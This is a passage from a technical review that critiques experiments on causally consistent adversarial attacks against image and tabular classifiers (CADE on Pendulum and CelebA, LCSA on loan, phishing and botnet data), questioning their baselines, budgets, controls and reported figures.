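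Simulated data can also make causal directions unusually easy to learn. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) reports that common simulation methods produce features whose variance tends to grow from cause to effect, and that some algorithms may exploit this. In the confounder graph, x₁ has a variance of 0.33, its effects x₂ and x₃ have variances of 3.0 and 0.44, and x₄, an effect of x₃, has a variance of 1.8, so sorting the features by variance gives a correct causal order. Training the causal models on scaled features would remove this pattern.

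Without such clues, the confounder graph is hard to orient, because it contains no collider and four different graphs imply the same independences among its features. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) tested a search algorithm on 50-variable chains without colliders. The algorithm found the right links but oriented them at random. They argue that the choice of benchmark implicitly determines which assumptions matter and what counts as success. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many arrows LCSA got right on their graphs. That number would help show whether its low consistency error came from learning the causes.

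Low noise also makes propagation and likelihood harder to tell apart, because the likelihood budget enforces a relation strictly only when the relation has little noise. Many relations in a loan table are much noisier than those in the synthetic graphs, so LCSA could stay within its likelihood budget there while omitting most of the effects that a change in income should have.

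## Experiments on images with a learned causal generator

CADE has to redraw the whole picture with the generator DEAR to shorten a shadow, whereas an attacker can change an applicant's income by writing a new number into the record. A high success rate in the image experiments of Cai and colleagues could therefore come from the intervention or from the redrawing.

### Pendulums and faces

The Pendulum drawings follow a design that *CausalVAE* (2020) introduced. In Cai and colleagues' version, the pendulum hangs at 0 to 45 degrees and the light shines at 45 to 90 degrees. The two angles exactly determine the shadow's length and position. The classifier predicts which of 50 intervals contains the pendulum's angle.

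CelebA contains photographs of faces, with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. Here the classifier predicts whether the person is young. The causal graph, taken from Shen and colleagues, links youth to gender, a receding hairline, make-up, chubbiness and eye bags.

Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values. With Shen and colleagues' settings, DEAR reduces a drawing to six numbers, four of which represent causal variables, and a face to 100 numbers, six of which represent causal variables. The generator adds random noise inside its layers, so the same numbers can produce slightly different images.

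Cai and colleagues attacked two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They trained an ordinary copy of each, and a defended copy on PGD adversarial examples that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 for the drawings and 4/255 for the faces.

The table gives attack success rates on the two copies of ResNet-50. Cai and colleagues made the examples on the ordinary copy, except in the last row. APGD is a refinement of PGD, used here with an L₁ budget. SAE changes an image's colours without a norm budget. CADE changes every causal variable except the target. For Pendulum, these variables are the target's Markov blanket.

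| Attack | Pendulum, ordinary | Pendulum, defended | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 0.5% |
| APGD (L₁) | 100% | 57.2% | 92.5% | 0.5% |
| SAE | 100% | 37.2% | 77.0% | 24.1% |
| CADE | 99.4% | 98.6% | 75.8% | 47.0% |
| CADE with random values | 87.6% | 87.3% | 25.9% | 25.8% |

(The rates near zero suggest that Cai and colleagues counted only pictures that the classifier got right before the attack.)

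On the ordinary network, PGD always succeeded, while CADE failed on about a quarter of the faces. CADE outperformed PGD only on the defended network.

### What the defended networks were up against

PGD's 0.3% is weak evidence of how well PGD could do against the defended ResNet-50, because the attack never used that network's gradients. Cai and colleagues report no white-box attack on any defended network. On the drawings, PGD's examples hardly transferred even to the undefended VGG-16, fooling it only 0.8% of the time. On the faces, they fooled the undefended VGG-16 51.2% of the time, about as often as CADE's did (52.7%). The defended VGG-16 resisted nearly all of PGD's faces, so the training did matter there, but it still got 47.2% of CADE's wrong.

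The budgets of the two attacks can't be converted into each other. PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. CADE could change each latent variable by up to 30% of its range for the drawings and 70% for the faces. In the equations behind the drawings, 30% of the range would let the light's angle change by up to 13.5 degrees and the shadow grow or shrink by up to 4 units, compared with a pendulum length of 9.5 units. A pixel that goes from background to shadow presumably changes by far more than 8/255, so PGD could not have made the same change to the image.

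A causal attack is supposed to leave the norm ball, so this isn't a fault in CADE. But the defended networks had been trained only against small pixel changes, and their failures show that such training doesn't protect against large changes to the scene. An attack without a causal model could also have shown this. SAE, for example, fooled the defended ResNet-50 on 37.2% of the drawings just by changing colours.

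Even the choice of norm makes a large difference. APGD's budget of 12 would let it switch 12 of the 12,288 colour values from one extreme to the other. PGD's changes could add up to about 385, or 32 times as much. Yet on the drawings APGD fooled the defended network 57.2% of the time and PGD 0.3%. Much of the gap between PGD and CADE could therefore come from the kind of pixel change each attack is allowed to make rather than from whether it respects causes.

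A better comparison would use both methods to attack the defended networks directly. It would also need an attack that uses the same generator and latent budgets but ignores the causal graph.

### Changing the light without the generator

As a useful control, Cai and colleagues changed the Pendulum variables at random and drew the results with the simulator that had produced the dataset. Changing the light's angle almost never fooled a classifier, but changing the shadow's length or position did.

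They relate the result for the light to their Proposition 3, because the intervention leaves the mechanisms unchanged. A simpler explanation is that the training data could have contained the new picture, since the light's angle is independent of the pendulum's and the simulator recomputes the shadow. A classifier that does well on ordinary test pictures should therefore do well on this one too.

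The results were very different when the images were generated with DEAR. The table shows the rates for single variables, with either gradients from the ordinary ResNet-50 or random values.

| Variable changed | Gradients, ordinary | Gradients, defended | Random, ordinary | Random, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light angle | 75.3% | 72.8% | 57.7% | 59.0% |
| Shadow length | 98.6% | 96.3% | 84.2% | 83.2% |
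| Shadow position | 95.0% | 93.9% | 72.2% | 74.6% |

Of Cai and colleagues' two explanations, gradients and imperfect pictures, only the second can account for the 57.7%, since that attack used no gradients.

Some of the error may come from DEAR's causal equations. If the pendulum's angle is y and the light's angle is t, the shadow's length in the simulator simplifies to

9.5 × (sin y + cos y / tan t)

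Lowering the light from 90 to 45 degrees lengthens the shadow by 9.5 if the pendulum hangs straight down, but by only 6.7 if it hangs at 45 degrees. DEAR transforms each variable separately and then adds the effects, and no choice of transformations reproduces the formula for shadow length exactly. The learned model will therefore get at least some shadows slightly wrong when the light moves, however long it trains.

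The drawing itself may be a bigger problem because the classes are narrow. If the 50 intervals are equally wide, each covers 0.9 degrees, and redrawing the pendulum half a degree off would put 56% of the pictures in a different class. The pivot is 10 units from the left edge, so the picture is probably about 20 units wide. At that scale, half a degree moves the pendulum's end by about a quarter of a pixel. A classifier that detected this shift and output the new class would be right about the picture, but the test would count it as fooled.

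The rates for random changes to the light fit this explanation. They were between 57.7% and 59.0% on all four networks, ordinary and defended, as one would expect if redrawing had moved many pendulums into a neighbouring class. But the four networks could also share a weakness to blurred edges. One could check by encoding and redrawing the pictures without changing any variable, then counting the mistakes. Cai and colleagues don't report this count or how many degrees off the wrong answers were.

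For a rough estimate of what the intervention adds, suppose the generator's faults alone cause errors on 57.7% of the pictures. Random changes to all three variables raise the error rate to 87.6%, so they fool the classifier on about 71% of the pictures it would still have classified correctly after the generator redrew them. The shadow therefore probably matters a good deal, even after allowing for the generator's faults.

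The simulator gives cleaner evidence of this, because it draws the pendulum at exactly the original angle. But the training data may have taught the networks to rely on the shadow, because 15% of the drawings contain random errors in the pendulum's angle. If the shadows in those drawings still followed the correct angle, which the description doesn't specify, then the label matched the shadow whenever the pendulum and shadow disagreed. A network that learned this would fail when an attack changes the shadow but keeps the label that matches the pendulum. The experiment would still show that classifiers rely on a child of the target, but on data that made the child an unusually reliable guide to the label.

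The same control would be worth running on more complicated scenes. In *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out that Pendulum has only four variables and no irrelevant ones. They used 3D rendering software to make two datasets of objects and shadows, with seven and eight variables, including an object colour that affects none of the others. Because the scenes are rendered, researchers could again compare a learned generator's images with exact ones.

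### A shortened shadow and a wrong ratio

CADE has effects to update only when the attack changes the light alone, because the shadow's length and position cause no other variable and the attack on all three variables sets the shadow too. The attack on the light is also the one that almost never works when the image is drawn exactly.

The Pendulum attacks that work in the simulator do so by producing impossible scenes. Shortening the shadow without changing the two angles is like changing the debt-to-income ratio without changing the debt or the income. Causal attacks were meant to avoid this kind of inconsistency.

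Cai and colleagues can correctly reply that, within the theory, a hard intervention replaces the shadow's equation, so the old geometry no longer applies. *CausalVAE* is also meant to create pictures with a pendulum and a light but no shadow. In a real room, though, someone would need another lamp or a screen to change the shadow, and either might appear in the photograph. A likelihood budget like LCSA's would reject the shortened shadow outright, because the shadow's equation has no noise.

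### Faces

On CelebA, CADE sets all five attributes other than youth, so again it has no effects left to update. Cai and colleagues suggest that only 75.8% of the attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded because the causal graph is incomplete. An incomplete graph could affect the attack through DEAR's training, but the attack doesn't use the graph's arrows once it has fixed all five attributes. It seems at least as likely that some attacks failed because changing these attributes leaves much of the face unchanged, and the classifier can still use the unchanged parts.

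In one of their examples, the altered face looks more feminine but is still balding. They suggest that classifiers fail on this combination because it is rare in the training data. That is plausible, but the failure could also occur because DEAR generated the face badly, and the example doesn't show which explanation is right.

The graph is also doubtful. When Shen and colleagues gave DEAR only the causal order of the attributes, it learned a large weight on the arrow from youth to gender, which they attribute to how the photographs were selected. They also mention hidden causes, such as staying up late, which might give someone eye bags and make them look chubby. Zhu and colleagues tested a different CelebA graph that treats age and gender as independent, and found that the data contradict it (p = 10⁻⁵). If they used all 202,599 images, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of only about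 0.01, so the test alone doesn't show a strong link. The large weight DEAR learned is more worrying, because a classifier could use gender as evidence of age.

The labels are also a problem. Make-up, eye bags and a receding hairline all affect how old someone looks, so people might change their answer too. On the defended network, 47.0% of the attacks succeeded, but Cai and colleagues report no human check, so we can't tell how many of those successes were real errors.

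The query-free version is the least impressive on faces. Random values fooled the defended ResNet-50 25.8% of the time, the best result on that network among attacks that don't use a substitute model. But SAE's colour changes, which were made on the ordinary ResNet-50 and use no information about faces or causes, reached 24.1%.

### Attacks that edit the content of an image

Researchers had already used generators to get past defences against pixel changes. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained a generator to draw images of a chosen class, then searched its latent space for images that a classifier mislabelled. They tested the attack on digit recognition and on gender recognition in CelebA faces.

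Each image was generated from scratch, so it had no original label to reuse. Instead, five paid workers labelled each image, with the option of saying that it belonged to no class, and an attack counted as successful only if the majority chose the intended class. In one test on digits, all the images had already fooled the classifier and would have counted as successes without the workers' labels. With those labels, the success rate was 88.8% overall but only 57.3% for the digit 1.

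That classifier came with a proof that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues say their attack doesn't break the defence, because the proof concerns a different kind of attack. CADE's results against networks trained on small pixel changes don't break that defence either, because the training also concerns a different kind of attack.

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) edited one attribute of a face at a time, such as hair colour, and left the others unchanged. Their attack blends the original and the edited face inside the generator. It works better when it blends the generator's internal features, which have thousands of adjustable numbers, than when it blends the attribute values. Some of its strength may therefore come from this extra freedom rather than the change of hair colour. They also tried to reduce the redrawing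 problem by searching, before each attack, for an input that the generator would redraw as closely as possible to the original photograph.

More recent work suggests that people often notice such edits. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people judge images from six attacks without pixel budgets. Three of the attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models (generators that build an image by removing noise), but none of the six passed as unmodified. The researchers count an attack as successful only if its images fool the classifier, keep the label that people would give, and look about as unmodified as ordinary images from the same source. CADE's published rates cover only the first requirement. Fazlija and colleagues also treat attacks with latent budgets as unrestricted, because such budgets do not limit changes to pixels. By that standard, SAE is a fairer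 comparison for CADE than PGD.

### Holding shortcuts fixed

*Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) distinguishes models that generate "what-if" images from methods that produce counterfactual explanations. DEAR is one of the generators, and later ones produce much better images, including high-resolution medical images. Repeating CADE's experiments with a later generator would help show how much of CADE's success depends on DEAR's poor image quality.

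*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CECAS, a method for explaining a classifier's prediction. CECAS uses PGD to move an image towards a chosen class while trying to hold fixed the features that merely correlate with the label. A separate network first divides the classifier's internal features into causal and spurious ones. CECAS then penalises changes in the prediction based on the spurious features alone, and a diffusion model removes the pixel noise that PGD leaves.

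Unlike CADE, CECAS is meant to change what determines the correct label, so when a classifier's prediction changes from "young" to "old", the new prediction may well be correct.

On high-quality CelebA faces, CECAS changed the classifier's age prediction for 96.15% of images, compared with 63.45% for ACE, an earlier method. ACE put dark patches on the chins of some women it was meant to make look older, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the correlation between beards and age in men. When they strengthened the penalty on spurious features, CECAS changed fewer predictions, and they conclude that many of the earlier changes had relied on shortcuts. That is probably part of the explanation, but almost any extra penalty makes a prediction harder to change, so a penalty of similar strength on randomly chosen features would have been a useful comparison.

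They evaluated the finished images with automatic measures and with the AI model GPT-4o, which scored the age images 6.19 out of 10, compared with 5.76 for ACE. Fazlija and colleagues found that GPT-4o consistently flagged only four of the six attacks that people noticed, so it isn't a reliable substitute for human judges.

CECAS also assumes that causal and spurious features are independent, and it has no equations for how a change in one attribute affects another. One of its measures counts how many attributes change besides the target. When the target was age, CECAS changed 5.33 other attributes on average, compared with 4.00 for DiME, another earlier method. Qiao and colleagues treat such changes as unintended. But getting older also turns hair grey, so a causally consistent image should change some of these attributes, and this measure would give it a worse score for doing so.

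## Experiments on real tabular data

Zhou and colleagues tested LCSA on the same five real datasets they used to count rule violations. LCSA doesn't redraw its inputs, so the main doubt about CADE's image experiments doesn't apply. But nobody knows the true equations behind these datasets, so LCSA's results can't be checked against correct counterfactuals.

### The comparison on five datasets

The datasets range from 11,430 web addresses to 1.2 million Lending Club loans. Zhou and colleagues attacked five kinds of neural network on each dataset. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which lets a network weigh features differently for each record. STG learns to switch features off, RLN learns how strongly to restrain each weight, and VIME first trains by filling in missing values. The researchers compared LCSA with six other attacks and allowed each attack to change a record by up to 0.5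 in the L₂ or L∞ norm, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

The table gives robust accuracy under the L₂ budget, averaged over the five networks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The table leaves out the graph search BF*, which was the weakest attack on every dataset except CTU.

| Dataset | No attack | PGD | Adv-VAE | CaFA | CAPGD | MOEVA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing) | 93.4% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 39.7% | 34.8% | 69.5% | 10.0% |
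| LCLD (loans) | 67.7% | 36.3% | 30.9% | 25.5% | 19.4% | 43.0% | 11.8% |
| CTU (botnets) | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 80.1% | 60.1% |
| WIDS (intensive care) | 76.5% | 62.9% | 61.1% | 54.7% | 47.6% | 62.0% | 40.2% |
| Malware | 95.1% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 92.5% | 91.9% | 93.5% | 88.9% |

The networks differed greatly in how much accuracy they lost. On URL, TabTransformer's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 34.7% under PGD, 11.3% under CAPGD and 2.1% under LCSA. On CTU, TabTransformer and STG both stayed at 95.3% under every attack. But LCSA reduced VIME's accuracy on CTU from 95.1% to 14.5%, while PGD had no effect.

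These accuracies are probably the share of phishing addresses, botnet connections and so on that the network detects. Only 0.7% of the CTU records are botnet traffic, so a program that labelled every record harmless would have an ordinary accuracy of 99.3%, and 95.3% would be a poor result. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested the same five kinds of network on URL, LCLD and WIDS. They report the same figures as Zhou and colleagues for unaltered URL and WIDS records, and they define accuracy as accuracy on the class that the attacker wants to disguise.

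Zhou and colleagues report that LCSA did best in 45 of 50 settings, counting four ties on CTU where no attack changed anything. It lost the other five, all on WIDS or malware, to CAPGD, CaFA or Adv-VAE.

LCSA was also weaker under the L∞ budget than under the L₂ budget in 21 of the 25 pairs of dataset and network. This is unexpected, because a change of total length 0.5 can't move any feature by more than 0.5, so the L∞ budget permits everything the L₂ budget does and more. VIME's accuracy on the loan data was 2.9% under L₂ and 15.7% under L∞, so the L∞ search must have missed many successful examples. The likely cause is LCSA's clipping under L∞, which can push records over the likelihood budget. These results reflect how well each attack searched at least as much as how vulnerable the networks were.

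### Which altered records count

An altered record counts as a success only if it stays within the likelihood budget γ, which Zhou and colleagues compute from the causal models that LCSA learned. They designed LCSA to meet this budget, but the other six attacks don't take it into account. Zhou and colleagues therefore evaluate all seven attacks using the same causal models that LCSA uses.

The published results on smaller budgets confirm that the rule affects the other attacks. CAPGD has no setting for γ, yet accuracy on URL under CAPGD rises from 29.0% to 33.3% as γ tightens from the median of the training scores to the 10th percentile. Accuracy under LCSA rises by about the same amount, from 10.0% to 14.5%. These similar increases are weak evidence that the budget affects both attacks equally, because with 63 features the two percentiles are probably close together and the test hardly varies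 the rule. Scoring all the attacks with no likelihood budget would be more informative.

Djilani and colleagues' experiments provide something close to that. They ran CAPGD on the same kinds of network with a budget of 0.5, apparently also in the L₂ norm, and checked the records it produced against each dataset's explicit rules. They also ran CAA, the combination of CAPGD and MOEVA that Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy presented in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. The table gives averages over the five networks.

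| Dataset | CAPGD, judged by γ | CAPGD, judged by rules | CAA, judged by rules | LCSA, judged by γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 34.8% | 32.9% | 26.4% | 10.0% |
| LCLD | 19.4% | 20.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| WIDS | 47.6% | 46.5% | 45.3% | 40.2% |

CAPGD's averages differ by less than two points between the two ways of judging, so the circular rule doesn't seem to explain why CAPGD lost to LCSA, at least on these datasets.

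MOEVA's success rate may have dropped more. Djilani and colleagues found that, against TabTransformer on the loan data, CAPGD reduced accuracy to 36.9% and MOEVA then reduced it to 5.6%. MOEVA therefore fooled the network on 31% of all records, counting only those where CAPGD had failed. Zhou and colleagues ran MOEVA on every record, and it fooled the same kind of network on only 12%. Either the likelihood budget excluded many records that satisfied the explicit rules, or Zhou and colleagues ran MOEVA with a weaker setup.

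Zhou and colleagues left CAA out because they had already tested its two parts separately. But a combined attack succeeds wherever either part does, so it can be much stronger than either one alone. On the loan data, CAA was stronger than LCSA against three of the five networks, and the two were nearly equal on average.

LCSA might also do worse if its records were checked against explicit rules. Before any repair, 22.6% of its loan records broke a rule. If successful and unsuccessful records broke rules equally often, discarding the invalid ones would raise LCSA's average on the loans from 11.8% to about 24%, making it weaker than CAPGD. The same correction gives about 45% on WIDS, level with CAA, and about 13% on URL, still half of CAA's figure. The correction is rough, and a repair step might make some of the discarded records valid. But URL is the only one of these datasets where LCSA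 seems likely to keep its lead under either way of judging the records.

The attacks may also have differed in which features they could change. Lending Club controls 19 of the 27 input features in the loan data, and the dataset treats those 19 as fixed. The published constraints on LCSA's search don't mention fixed features. If its ripple changed them, LCSA could change more features than an attack that kept them fixed. Some of those changes might be justified. For example, a borrower can't set their own interest rate, but the lender may offer a lower one when the borrower's income rises. A causal attack could forbid direct changes to such a feature and still let it change when its causes do.

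### Conflicting figures for small budgets

A budget of 0.5 is large, so the results for smaller changes matter. For URL, with the strictest budgets tested (ε = 0.1 and γ at the 10th percentile), Zhou and colleagues write that LCSA reduces accuracy to 25.4%, but their heat map shows 62.1% for the same setting. A small consistent change would get most phishing addresses past the networks if the first figure is correct, but not if the second is.

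The heat map is probably closer to the intended results. An appendix gives a range of 48% to 62% for ε = 0.1, which agrees with the map. The 25.4% in the text appears on the map at ε = 0.3, so it may have been taken from the wrong row. The text also gives 4.5% for a middle setting where the map has 20.1%, and no value on the URL map is as low as 4.5%.

If the map is right, LCSA's lead over CAPGD shrinks as the budgets tighten. With the loosest budgets shown, accuracy is 10.0% under LCSA and 29.0% under CAPGD, compared with 62.1% and 71.4% with the strictest.

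The WIDS heat map also conflicts with the reported accuracies. It shows 88.5% for LCSA with the strictest budgets, although the networks average 76.5% with no attack and the best reaches only 79.7%. An attack can't raise accuracy, because records that a network already gets wrong remain errors under the stated scoring rule. The maps must therefore use a different measure or contain mistakes. The proceedings version still has the conflicting figures, and the conference page, where Zhou and colleagues repeat the count of 45 out of 50, lists no correction.

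### Removing propagation

Zhou and colleagues also switched off parts of LCSA one at a time. The most important variant keeps LCSA's gradient-based handling of categories but changes each feature independently. Another keeps propagation but uses cruder causal models that treat categories as ordinary numbers. The table gives robust accuracy, followed by the share of altered records within the likelihood budget.

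| Dataset | Full LCSA | Crude causal models | No propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 10.3% / 98.5% | 18.7% / 62.3% | 23.3% / 64.4% |
| LCLD | 11.7% / 97.2% | 21.3% / 58.9% | 31.5% / 55.8% |
| CTU | 58.0% / 99.1% | 68.9% / 72.0% | 93.1% / 73.2% |
| WIDS | 38.4% / 96.8% | 48.2% / 65.1% | 66.4% / 74.3% |
| Malware | 89.6% / 96.2% | 93.1% / 55.4% | 94.2% / 70.3% |

Without propagation, the attack is much weaker on every dataset except malware, where even the full version achieves little. Zhou and colleagues conclude that differentiability alone isn't enough and that propagation is essential. However, they describe the variant without propagation as PGD with LCSA's treatment of categories, so it probably dropped the likelihood penalty too. Testing an attack with the penalty but without propagation would separate their effects.

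Step size could also explain part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues used a step of 0.5 for LCSA after finding that it converged slowly at 0.1. They gave the PGD baseline a step of 0.1 and five random restarts, and don't say which step the variant without propagation used. The two step sizes aren't directly comparable, because the length of LCSA's step also depends on the gradient, but only LCSA's step size seems to have been tuned on these datasets.

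On four of the five datasets, attacks using the crude causal models kept fewer records within the likelihood budget than the attack with no propagation. They still fooled the networks more often than that attack, and achieved between a quarter and two-thirds of the full attack's gain in strength. Moving related features together therefore seems to help the search even when the causal model describes their relations badly. This supports the claim that propagation improves optimisation, but it also means that a strong attack is poor evidence of an accurate causal model.

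The two measures seem slightly inconsistent on URL. Without propagation, 35.6% of the altered records are over budget. If these counted as correctly classified, as they do in the main comparison, accuracy couldn't be much below 33%, but the table lists 23.3%. Perhaps the ablation didn't apply that rule, in which case it compares raw attack strength and avoids the circularity. Or perhaps Zhou and colleagues measured the share within budget before LCSA's final check, which would also explain why the full attack doesn't reach 100%.

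### Transfer to tree ensembles

Many companies classify tabular data with XGBoost or LightGBM, which add up the outputs of small decision trees. Trees have no useful gradient, so LCSA can't attack these models directly. Zhou and colleagues instead generated adversarial examples against TabNet on the URL data and tested them on both models.

| Attack on TabNet | XGBoost accuracy | LightGBM accuracy |
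|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| PGD | 78.5% | 81.2% |
| CaFA | 58.7% | 61.9% |
| CAPGD | 51.2% | 64.5% |
| Adv-VAE | 49.4% | 52.8% |
| MOEVA | 37.1% | 49.6% |
| LCSA | 32.4% | 35.1% |

They attribute this to trees learning rules about combinations of features. A change to one feature may cross one threshold and leave the record in a region with few training records, whereas a coordinated change can cross several thresholds and place the record among ordinary records of the other class. This is plausible, but they didn't run the transfer test without propagation. MOEVA, which uses no causal model, comes within five points of LCSA on XGBoost.

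Transfer also depends heavily on details unrelated to causes. When Djilani and colleagues made CAA examples against TabNet, XGBoost still caught 77.9% of the phishing addresses, far more than when Zhou and colleagues tested either of CAA's two parts. With CAA examples made against TabTransformer, XGBoost caught 46.6%. One possible reason is that attacks differ in how far past the classifier's boundary they go before stopping, and a record that barely fools one model may not fool another.

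Good transfer between classifiers is ambiguous for loans. If an altered record leads several unrelated classifiers to predict that the borrower will repay, the classifiers may share a weakness, or the record may now describe a borrower who really would repay. Zhou and colleagues keep the original label, so their test can't distinguish these cases. This matters less for phishing, because editing an address doesn't change what its owner intends.

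### What the anomaly detector flags

A lender or a bank's security team might check whether records look strange before classifying them. Zhou and colleagues simulated this with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and flags records that end up alone after few splits. The table shows the share of each attack's successful examples that the forest flagged.

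| Dataset | PGD | Adv-VAE | CaFA | CAPGD | MOEVA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 70.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 19.4% |
| LCLD | 58.1% | 59.4% | 21.3% | 49.6% | 26.5% | 10.3% |
| CTU | 98.3% | 79.8% | 73.7% | 85.6% | 70.2% | 52.9% |
| WIDS | 90.4% | 92.7% | 63.2% | 78.5% | 60.6% | 33.7% |
| Malware | 75.4% | 55.3% | 39.7% | 62.4% | 48.3% | 23.2% |

The detector's results are better evidence than the share of records within the likelihood budget, because the detector does not use LCSA's causal models. LCSA had the lowest rate on every dataset, often by a wide margin.

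Zhou and colleagues don't report how many unaltered records the isolation forest flags, and users can set that rate almost as they like. If it flags 20% of ordinary phishing addresses, it can't distinguish LCSA's from them, but if the rate is 2%, it flags LCSA's ten times as often. In any case, it caught over half of LCSA's examples on CTU.

It's also unclear what "successful" means for the other attacks. LCSA's successes all passed its own plausibility check. If CAPGD's did not, the detector test compared a screened group with an unscreened one. If they did, the detector flagged many records that were within the likelihood budget, so one of the two measures plausibility poorly.

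An isolation forest is also better at detecting extreme values than broken relations between features. A loan application with an income of $72,000, a debt of $18,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30 has three ordinary values, so random splits would rarely isolate it, even though the ratio should be 0.25. A low flag rate is therefore better evidence that an attack avoids rare values than that its records are consistent.

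### Direction and correlation

LCSA's learned models contain both correlations between features and arrows from causes to effects. Zhou and colleagues argue that the arrows matter because methods that learn only correlations treat one-way dependencies, such as tax bracket's dependence on income, as if they ran both ways. Their main example is Adv-VAE, the attack from *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*.

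Adv-VAE trains an autoencoder, which compresses each record into 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructs it. The attack searches for a small change to those numbers that makes the classifier mislabel the reconstructed record. Correlated features tend to change together because the compressed form is too small to store them separately.

Adv-VAE worked well on phishing data in its designers' own tests on three classifiers. All of PGD's altered records were outliers, compared with 8% to 18% of Adv-VAE's, and Adv-VAE still fooled the classifiers on 74% to 98% of records. On two other datasets, electricity prices and handwritten digits recorded as pen positions, almost none of PGD's records were outliers, so Adv-VAE had little to improve. Adv-VAE failed on a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records, where it fooled the classifiers at most 13% of the time and PGD fooled them at least 88% of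 the time. The autoencoder had reconstructed only 74% of the categories in that dataset correctly.

Like the validity test for LCSA, the outlier test relies on the model that produced the examples. It measures how far a record lies from the training data in the autoencoder's compressed space, where Adv-VAE is designed to keep its changes small. (As printed, the formula also compares the distance with a threshold meant for the squared distance. Because the compressed space has 16 dimensions, this would raise the cutoff from about 5 to about 26, so the test would miss many outliers.) On a version of the same phishing data, Zhou and colleagues' isolation forest flagged 48.1% of Adv-VAE's examples. For both attacks, the examples score as much more plausible under the model that produced them than under an outside detector.

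LCSA's advantage over Adv-VAE doesn't show that causal direction matters, because the attacks differ in too many other ways. For example, Adv-VAE compresses each record into a few numbers and loses detail, whereas LCSA adds changes to the exact record. CaFA's mined rules don't specify which feature causes which either, yet CaFA achieves most of LCSA's improvement over PGD in detection rates on URL, loans and malware. On URL, the detection rate falls from 70.2% with PGD to 32.7% with CaFA and 19.4% with LCSA.

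A more direct test would retrain LCSA with the features in a random order. Given enough arrows, any order can describe the same joint distribution, so the retrained model could capture the correlations while reversing many of the causal relationships. If the attack stayed equally strong, its strength wouldn't depend on the direction of the arrows. Zhou and colleagues reversed arrows only in their synthetic data, where the attack still worked but the records it produced badly violated the true equations.

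On real data, even this test would show only whether causal direction makes the attack stronger. The explicit rules and the isolation forest depend only on the finished record, and the likelihood score can be the same whichever way an arrow points. None of these measures would detect that an attack had raised a borrower's income as a result of raising their savings. To detect that, researchers would need records of the same people before and after a change such as an inheritance.

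Current benchmarks don't supply such data. *TabAttackBench* (2025) evaluates attacks on eleven datasets for effectiveness and imperceptibility, but its five attacks, including PGD, come from research on images and don't propagate changes from one feature to others. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing key challenges of adversarial attacks and defenses in the tabular domain*, require altered records to respect the dependencies among features so that they remain indistinguishable from ordinary data. This requirement concerns correlation and, like *TabAttackBench*, doesn't account for causal direction.

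### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. They classify a new record by taking it as input together with a set of labelled examples, with no further training. Researchers generated the tables for the first TabPFN partly with structural causal models, so one might hope that such a model would resist attacks that ignore causal structure.

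Djilani and colleagues' results give little support for that hope. CAA reduced TabPFN v2's accuracy from 59.7% to 9.0% on the loan data, from 97.1% to 25.2% on URL and from 70.7% to 30.8% on WIDS. TabICL did about as badly. This fits the theory of where to intervene, since a model that predicts as well as possible from ordinary data will use the target's effects as well as its causes. But CAA follows explicit rules rather than a causal model, so the test doesn't show how these models would respond to a causally consistent change.

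The same experiments show how much an attack's success depends on computing effort. CAA normally runs MOEVA for 100 rounds. Both models' accuracy on URL fell by more than half when the number of rounds increased from 50 to 200. Zhou and colleagues ran MOEVA at its default settings, so their figures probably understate what it could do with more time.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets. They then repeated each test with random noise of the same maximum size, a control that the LCSA experiments lack. Their attack trains a small network to imitate the target and runs a version of PGD on that network. It doesn't enforce relations between features, and they acknowledge that some of the altered records may not correspond to possible traffic.

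On one dataset, with a budget of 0.05 standard deviations per feature, the attack fooled TabICL 35 percentage points more often than noise did. At 0.5 standard deviations, the difference was less than one point because noise had become nearly as effective. On the other dataset, the attack's advantage instead grew with the budget, from almost nothing to 51 points. A high success rate with a large budget can therefore mean either that the attack found a real weakness or that almost any change of that size would have worked.

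LCSA's L∞ budget lets every feature move by up to half its range, so the same doubt applies to it. A control would pass random shifts through the learned causal models under the same budgets. Cai and colleagues ran a similar test by giving CADE random values, which still fooled classifiers on most of the pendulum drawings.

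## Training classifiers on causally consistent perturbations

In adversarial training, an attack alters the training records at every step, and the classifier learns to label the altered versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation around the attacker's maximisation. To train on causally consistent examples instead, one replaces the norm ball with a causal set C(x), such as the sets of counterfactuals defined earlier:

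minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x′, y) over x′ in C(x) ]

Ehyaei and colleagues call this causal adversarial learning.

### The effect on a linear model

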